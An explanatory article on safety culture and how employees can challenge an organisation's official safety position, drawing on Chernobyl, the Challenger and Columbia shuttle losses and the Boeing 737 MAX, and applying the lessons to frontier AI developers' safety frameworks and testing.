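# Safety culture in AI companies and how staff can challenge the official position before an accident

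## What safety culture means and why internal challenge matters

Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when safety conflicts with other aims, such as meeting a launch date, staying within budget or protecting its reputation. Nuclear specialists introduced the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Accident investigators in aviation, rail and shipping later adopted it, and researchers now apply it to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Safety culture matters most when an employee believes that the organisation's leaders are wrong about a danger, because it influences whether the employee speaks up and whether the leaders investigate.

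### How the term arose

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an experiment meant to improve safety. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year. It used the phrase again in 1988, still without settling what it meant. INSAG's fourth report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA has since widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, as the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture*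 (2019) shows.

INSAG used "overriding priority" to mean that safety should, where necessary, win against production and project schedules. The part of the definition about significance is harder to apply, because somebody has to judge how significant a problem is. An engineer who knows that a valve sticks and a director who does not will reach different judgements in good faith, so applying the definition depends on what they tell each other. INSAG asked individuals for a "questioning attitude", including asking before a task what could go wrong and what would follow if it did. It asked managers to learn from errors and to avoid punishing people in ways that would lead them to hide their mistakes. It also expected every nuclear organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added observable signs of safety culture and a long set of questions for self-examination.

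The Chernobyl accident fit the definition better than INSAG first knew. INSAG's 1986 report mostly blamed the operators. Soviet specialists contradicted that account in 1991, as *Three Decades after Chernobyl* recounts, and INSAG revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). The revised report gave more weight to the reactor's design and still listed poor safety culture among the causes. Specialists had known about the design fault before the accident. Inserting the control rods, which should slow the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up. Tests at two new reactors, including the one that later exploded, had revealed this in December 1983, according to the Chornobyl power station's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*. The institutes responsible for the design considered the effect and its possible consequences, but the industry carried out its plans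 to upgrade reactors of this type slowly or not at all.

Soviet officials also kept news of accidents from people in the industry who needed it. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason cites the nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years nuclear power stations did not notify one another of accidents, so none could learn from another's.

### Why stated values and practice come apart

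A company can have good written policies and still ignore a warning. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered an explanation in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984). He argued that an observer has to look beyond what is visible in an organisation to find the beliefs that drive it. He distinguished three levels of culture, which the IAEA later used as the basis for its training guidance in *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002).

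The top level of culture consists of visible practices, which Schein called artefacts, such as the safety policy statement, the award ceremony and whether workers wear their protective equipment. The next level is stated values, for instance that safety is the top priority or that errors are opportunities to learn. The deepest level is underlying assumptions, which members of the group take so much for granted that they seldom put them into words. The IAEA's examples include the beliefs that carelessness causes accidents and that people have to take risks to meet targets. Schein's chapter *Levels of culture* explains that assumptions are hard to question because people can agree to differ about values but dismiss anyone who does not share a basic assumption as a foreigner or a crank. They may therefore reject an objection that contradicts such an assumption before looking at the evidence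 for it.

In a hypothetical AI company, the handbook allows any engineer to delay a model's release, leaders tell every staff meeting that safety comes first, and the sign-off form has a box for objections. An engineer notices that one test for dangerous behaviour gives different results on different days, and she asks for a week to find out why. Her manager thanks her and asks whether she can show by Friday that the model is dangerous. She can't without the week she asked for, and the model is released on Monday. Nobody punishes her, but her colleagues learn that the company assumes a model is safe until somebody proves it isn't. An auditor who read the handbook and the form would find nothing wrong with either.

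Workers who break safety rules can have good reasons. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), Schein describes how a consultant uncovers assumptions by asking a group of workers which rules matter in their job, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why. He tells of operators in New York who left off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. A manager who simply enforced the rule would not have learned that it created a hazard.

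Schein also observed that an organisation rarely has one view of safety. In his account, executives attend mostly to finances and tend to measure their care for safety by the absence of scandal and by injury figures below the industry average. Engineers would like to build in more defences than the budget allows. Operators want good training and enough people to cope with the surprises that occur in even the most standardised work. Executives are usually the ones who announce that a company's work is safe, while engineers and operators have much of the evidence. Because of these differences, Schein doubted that a whole organisation has a single "safety culture", one of several criticisms of the concept.

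### What a safety culture consists of

Reason had a more practical complaint about INSAG's definition. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), he called it a "motherhood" statement, which described an ideal but gave no means of reaching it. He accepted that managers can do little to change adults' values directly. But they can change practices, and he thought new ways of acting would in time produce new ways of thinking. So he divided safety culture into parts that an organisation could build.

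The central part is an *informed culture*, in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of the human, technical and organisational factors that determine its safety. Reason regarded this as almost the same as a safety culture. It depends on a *reporting culture*, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. They will do so only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly, which requires a *just culture*. In a just culture, managers encourage and even reward people who supply safety information, and everyone knows the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Reason rejected a general amnesty because staff would not find it credible if it covered sabotage or recklessness.

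He added a *flexible culture*, in which control passes to the experts on the spot when events move fast or turn dangerous and returns to the normal hierarchy afterwards. The last is a *learning culture*, which requires the competence to draw the right conclusions from the information and the will to make large changes when they are needed.

An organisation can have some of these parts and lack others. For example, it may collect thousands of reports and change nothing. Reason thought that organisations with good and bad cultures differ most in what they do about the weaknesses they already know of, since even a good culture does not reveal every weakness in a complex system. One of his examples was Barings Bank. Shortly before it collapsed, its managers in London noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later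 conceded that there was no excuse for not putting the books first, "but there was always something else more pressing."

Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, classified organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on software teams, describes his three types. In a *pathological* organisation, where personal power comes first, people hide bad news and leaders punish the messenger. A *bureaucratic* organisation runs on rules and departmental boundaries, and it neglects the messenger. A *generative* organisation puts the task first, and its leaders train people to bring bad news. *The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, summarises the three types as organisations that hide, restrain or value information. Westrum's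 evidence that the types predict accidents comes mostly from case studies, so the scheme is more useful for describing organisations than for predicting accidents.

A bureaucratic culture is easy to mistake for a healthy one. Staff can submit concerns through a form, they receive an acknowledgement and nobody is punished for raising them, but the decision doesn't change. Westrum's account of good information helps explain how this happens without ill will. He held that information should cover what the receiver needs to know, arrive in time and come in a form the receiver can use. A safety warning often has trouble meeting the first two criteria at once, because early warnings rest on thin evidence and better evidence tends to come late.

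### Terms for disagreement inside an organisation

An organisation's *official position* is what its leaders say, internally or publicly, about how safe its work is. An *internal challenge* is a statement by someone inside the organisation, made to people who could act on it, that the official position is wrong, unproven or incomplete. Complaining to a colleague or leaking to a newspaper may do some good, but neither counts as an internal challenge. A challenger only has to show that the evidence does not support the claim of safety, not that a disaster is coming. The engineer in the invented example made this point about the evidence, but her manager answered as if she had called the model dangerous.

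Researchers who study organisations call it *voice* when employees tell their superiors about a problem, and *silence* when they knowingly withhold it. Silence is difficult for managers to detect because, when they hear no objections, they cannot tell whether staff agree or are afraid. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or mock a member for admitting an error or raising a problem. A team can have psychological safety and still build an unsafe product, for example if managers ignore the problems its members raise.

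A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reason argues for collecting reports of near misses because, when nothing goes wrong, people presume that nothing is happening and that they can carry on as before. Near misses can correct that impression without the harm of an accident. But people can interpret the same near miss as a defence that nearly failed or as one that held. An organisation that always prefers the second, more comfortable interpretation is moving towards the *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no harm.

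### The setting in AI companies

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies state their official positions on safety in interviews and staff meetings, but mainly in a few kinds of document.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules for how it will test models for severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the most prominent. Thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. Campos and colleagues argue that the rules work best as if-then commitments: if tests show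 that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, the developer must have safeguards of matching strength in place.

A *system card* accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran, their results and the safeguards it chose. A *risk report* is broader and gives the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose at a given time and why that level is acceptable. Employees may object that a decision broke the framework, that a system card presents a test result misleadingly, or that a risk report's conclusion does not follow from its evidence.

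Outsiders know less than staff about how much risk a developer accepts. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues found that no developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate, which left most third parties unable to work out the limit from a developer's safeguards. They contrasted this with aviation, where the US regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. If a developer sets its own limit and leaves it vague, the staff who were present when it was set are best able to notice that it has changed.

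Staff also tend to learn of a hazard first because developers test their models during training and before release. Employees and invited outsiders do much of this testing, including *red-teaming*, in which they deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. A tester may know of a troubling result well before the system card appears, and if the company uses the model only internally, there may be no system card at all. Testers also know things that a finished document can leave out, such as how little time they had or which result they never managed to explain. Regulators see mainly what the company volunteers or what the law obliges it to hand over. However, users and independent researchers do find faults in released models that the developer's own staff missed.

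Knowing about a hazard early may do little to prevent an accident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examined disasters in older industries, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They conclude that the hazards were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They see the same preconditions across the information technology sector, including cultures of "no bad news", relentless rush and weak internal controls. Kroll and colleagues dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI, so their argument about organisations does not depend on a forecast of how dangerous the technology will become. Their argument is limited because it starts from accidents. Companies that never had an accident probably ignored warnings too, and some of those warnings would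 have been mistaken.

An organization needs more than knowledge of a hazard for a warning to change a decision before harm occurs. Before the Chernobyl accident, specialists had measured the fault in the control rods, documented it and reported it to the institutes that could have corrected it, but the reactors kept running while the upgrades were delayed.

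## Warnings before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with all seven people aboard. Engineers had warned of the danger before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's flight. NASA had an elaborate system of safety reviews, and most of the people who dismissed the warnings were experienced engineers themselves.

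Before every launch, the companies that built parts of the shuttle certified in writing that those parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme, who was Arnold Aldrich in 1986. The reviews ended about two weeks before launch with a conference led by Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. A mission management team took over for the final 48 hours and asked everyone to report new problems.

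### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty protected them from the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it. The second ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol, the contractor in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised it, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings.

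In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water under pressure. The joint opened, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one of which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found no reply to either memo.

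In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept assuming that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

Hot gas first burned an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review for the third flight. After gas damaged two more joints in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. Headquarters approved the next flight on the understanding that some erosion might occur. The original design had allowed no erosion, but from then on burnt rings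 counted as acceptable if the damage stayed within the calculated limit.

One of the safety checks made the damage worse. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air into it, and the air blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the ring. On the first nine flights, which used lower test pressures, only one joint between segments had a damaged ring. After NASA raised the pressure to detect leaks more reliably, more than half of all missions had such damage. Engineers and managers at both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that each joint had passed its test.

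In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Soot blew past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease behind that ring "black just like coal". Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The analysis ran to 18 pages at Marshall, but the version that reached the headquarters review was a single page that did not mention temperature.

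Thiokol then tested how well the rubber ring sprang back when the metal pressing on it moved away. In a booster, the ring had to seal the joint within a fraction of a second. In the test, it stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Thiokol found worse damage in June 1985, when it took apart a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints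 to Aldrich's level, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He argued that the company had "mistakenly accepted" that it could fly without fear of failure while it studied improvements. If the same thing happened in a joint between segments, where the second ring could not keep up with the gap as it opened, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. If it failed, he warned, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of human life. He asked for a team to work on the problem at once.

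Lund announced a task force three weeks later. Thiokol and Marshall had just briefed senior officials at headquarters on the whole history of erosion, recommending faster work on the seals and continued flights in the meantime. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough to justify a fix before the next launch. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a 1 October report with "HELP!" and complained that other departments were delaying the task force by every possible means. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

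That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell supplied 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request and that Marshall's staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. The constraint therefore did not come up as an open item in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

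### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Ebeling gathered the seal engineers in Utah, and they agreed this was far colder than anything they had data for. He called Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked for a presentation and wanted Lund involved, so that the outcome would be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

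Two Marshall managers understood the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and proposed alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had raised only "some questions and issues" and did not tell Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the second ring to work. His main evidence was the soot from the cold flight a year earlier. Someone objected that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked soot, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that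 he had been trying to get better data since October.

Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said that given this advice he could not recommend launching.

Mulloy disagreed because he thought the data did not undermine NASA's existing reasons for flying. He cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device and not in an actual joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He conceded that he may have said NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

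Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah lasted about thirty. According to Boisjoly, the senior vice president, Jerald Mason, opened it by calling for a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, then gave up. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and also gave up. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers.

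When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. It rested on evidence that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and on the second ring as a backup. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that managers had a right to decide once they had heard the engineers, and that he saw "no point in me doing anything any further". McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida after the call. They told him the matter was not his concern and they would pass on his points as advice.

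Lund later tried to explain to the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews, Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he had not noticed this reversal at the time. The engineers could not prove it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's joints held the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Under the usual rule, the engineers' lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

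The next morning, Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle's orbiter, had the same difficulty. It had never seen so much ice on a launch pad and could not predict whether pieces would hit the craft. One of its vice presidents told the mission management team that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's managers did not take this as an objection to launching, partly because nobody from Rockwell had said "no-go". The commission agreed that Rockwell had been unclear, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident.

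Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the launch site, who were in charge of the final decision, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections about the O-rings. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings because he considered them a matter for his own level that he and Thiokol had settled. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

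### Whether better charts would have helped

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights that had damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had done, and found that damage was clearly more common at lower temperatures. Three of the twenty flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder.

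In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, blamed the engineers' charts and drew a graph of damage against temperature that he believed would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the graph relied on temperature data the engineers did not have that night and mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. They also said it plotted the wrong effect, because the engineers feared that gas would get past the ring before it sealed.

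The reply is convincing about what a few engineers could have drawn in an afternoon, but it is a weaker defence of the two organisations, which had a year after the cold flight to collect the temperatures. Even a perfect graph would have included no flight colder than 53°F, and the joints had held on every flight it showed. Such a graph would have given a careful manager good reason to wait without proving that the joint would fail.

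McDonald noticed a different weakness in the engineers' case. The 53°F figure was only the coldest temperature so far, so he could see why NASA disputed it. But he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature the motor was supposed to be qualified for. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would hardly cool in a few hours, however cold the air became.

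### Two explanations of the decision

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision-making process. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. The commission thought the people in charge would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's case was that managers failed to prevent a predictable accident when they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

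The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first read the commission's report in the same way. As she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and thought she had found "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the original documents, which showed that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. After each flight the engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the joints and tried to correct it, and the shuttle kept returning safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that the managers sincerely believed the risk was acceptable.

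Vaughan called the process behind this belief the *normalisation of deviance*. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she describes how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more, until flying with damaged rings was routine. Each decision looked reasonable because it departed only slightly from the one before. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that this can happen without villains. The people who approved the launch were competent, but their organisation had steadily given them information that supported a mistaken belief.

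Vaughan's second term, *structural secrecy*, means that the ordinary division of work keeps information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Aldrich gave the commission several examples. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly log sent to Aldrich's office. Money for new joint designs went directly between Marshall and headquarters, so he did not see spending that might have alerted him. Summaries also became shorter at each level, as happened with the 18-page analysis of the cold flight.

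Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. Hardy would not overrule the contractor, and he asked for its new recommendation in writing. Mulloy insisted that the launch met all of NASA's launch criteria. But NASA did not follow all its rules, since Marshall failed to report the launch constraint to Aldrich's level. The commission had also noticed the gradual acceptance of risk. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next attempt seem safer.

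The two accounts disagree most about whether senior officials would have stopped the launch if they had known the truth. The officials told the commission that they would have, but they said so after seven people had died. Headquarters had heard the erosion history in August 1985 and allowed flights to continue. That supports Vaughan's view that better reporting alone would not have been enough, because senior officials shared the belief that some erosion was acceptable. But the August briefing recommended continuing to fly. On the eve of the launch, the contractor's engineers opposed it, and Moore and Aldrich never had the chance to respond to that objection.

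### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

Light insulating foam from the shuttle's external fuel tank damaged Columbia. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter. Yet foam had hit the orbiter on every mission, and technicians repaired the damage after each landing. Vaughan recounts that NASA repeatedly accepted the risk without properly analyzing the hazard. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam from the same area of the tank struck a booster. Managers let the next shuttle fly before engineers had established the cause.

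About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece of foam hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Cameras recorded the strike, but the pictures did not show what it had done to the wing. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to use its satellites to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The board that investigated the accident found three requests for images, which had reached managers by different routes.

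Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, learned that someone was seeking images and tried to find out who needed them, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the strike. She found nobody with a formal requirement and stopped the request. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who had asked for images through his own department, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He never sent it, and he later told the board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

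The managers believed that foam could not endanger the shuttle. They classed the strike as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. Ham said at a meeting that not much could be done about damage during the flight. This belief gave managers less reason to look for damage, and it was probably too pessimistic. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether another shuttle could have rescued the crew. It judged a rescue difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

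The engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's had been. They needed images to show that the foam had damaged the wing, but the managers saw no need for images without evidence of damage. On 1 February 2003, as Columbia returned to the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and the shuttle broke up over Texas. The next day the programme manager told reporters, "We were comfortable with it," referring to the earlier foam strikes, and said he doubted that foam had caused the accident.

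### What had persisted since Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", as *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reported. The board traced the organisational causes to years of tight resources and schedule pressure, and a habit of treating the shuttle as a proven vehicle when it was still experimental. It also found that the safety staff had not provided the checks they were responsible for, and had said too little while the rest of the organisation tolerated foam strikes without enough engineering justification.

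According to Vaughan, investigators of both the Challenger and Columbia accidents had to ask why NASA kept flying with a known defect and why managers accepted the risk on each shuttle's last flight despite their engineers' concerns. The people had changed in the 17 years between the accidents, which Vaughan took as evidence that the causes lay in the organisation. In her 1996 book, she had predicted a second accident.

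The board's report is weaker evidence for her theory than it may appear, because she testified to the board, joined its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The events themselves, such as the long record of foam strikes and the refusal to obtain images, are better evidence.

The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance after the second accident could by itself keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA was to complete before the next flight, and called for an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA later adopted a formal procedure for dissent.

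## Warnings before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of the Titan submersible

Boeing, the American aircraft maker, and OceanGate, a small submersible company in Washington State, each sold a product while vouching for its safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive. Employees at both companies had given warnings, some about the fault that later killed people and others about a different weakness.

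### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing developed the MAX after Airbus announced a new version of the A320. Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. Barkett and colleagues explain that this was faster and cheaper. Regulators could also treat the MAX as a variant of a familiar plane, which spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots.

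The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

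*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a near miss the day before the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches.

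The next crew therefore lacked the most useful information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave false readings after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

### Engineers' questions about the design

Boeing had evidence of the danger as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond after MCAS activated without cause in a flight simulator. The pilot described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis followed federal guidance and assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

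In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after test pilots reported trouble with the system, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, and Boeing kept the design. The colleague was wrong, because MCAS did not compare the two sensors and could not detect a plausible but false reading.

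The two engineers had identified the defect that brought down both aircraft, but they asked questions and did not say that the 737 MAX was unsafe. A colleague can settle a question with one reassuring sentence, which leaves the person who asked little reason to persist. The emails show that some engineers suspected the risk and that at least one received a false reassurance. They do not establish the stronger claim by Barkett and colleagues that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks".

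Members of Congress confronted Boeing with the 2015 email at a hearing in October 2019. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, replied that the email showed an open culture in which engineers raised questions. He also said the single sensor had met the safety requirements. That defence depended on the assumption that pilots would react quickly, which the simulator test had already put in doubt.

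Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The House committee found that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and planned to downplay the system. It also found that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Anyone who questioned the sensor would have drawn attention to a feature that Boeing wanted regulators and airlines to regard as minor.

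### Delegated certification

The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing. Under *delegated certification*, it authorises certain company employees to examine and approve designs on its behalf. There is a practical case for this, since the company employs the people who know the design best and a regulator could hardly hire enough specialists to repeat their work. However, an employee who finds a fault must act against the immediate interests of the employer who sets their pay and promotion.

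In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. Of those who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to House investigators.

The survey does not establish that pressure changed any decision about MCAS, and employees who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But it does reveal a weakness in oversight, because the FAA depended on these employees to report problems, and more than a quarter of the respondents feared the consequences of reporting interference with their work. A low number of formal complaints would therefore have been weak evidence that interference was rare.

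FAA managers also overruled some of the agency's own engineers who raised concerns about certification, according to a congressional finding cited by Barkett and colleagues.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee answered that the regulatory system was flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their objection is stronger against the committee's judgements about motive than against the emails and the survey, which came from Boeing.

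Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement at frontier AI developers, which define, conduct and enforce their own safety tests. They add that expertise accumulates inside the companies building the systems, so outside bodies fall further behind each year. Their comparison leaves out that Boeing's employees applied rules the FAA had written, and that the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft. A frontier developer usually writes its own safety framework, so its staff have even less outside support when they think a test result falls short.

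### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX, gave a much blunter warning than the engineers had. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme there, and described exhausted workers, late parts and unfinished jobs while Boeing was raising the production rate. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, and recommended shutting down the production line until staff had caught up.

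The two men met in July. Pierson said that the armed forces, in which he had served, stopped operations over less serious safety problems. By his account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not stop the line, and Pierson retired in August. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2018 and to the board of directors in February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

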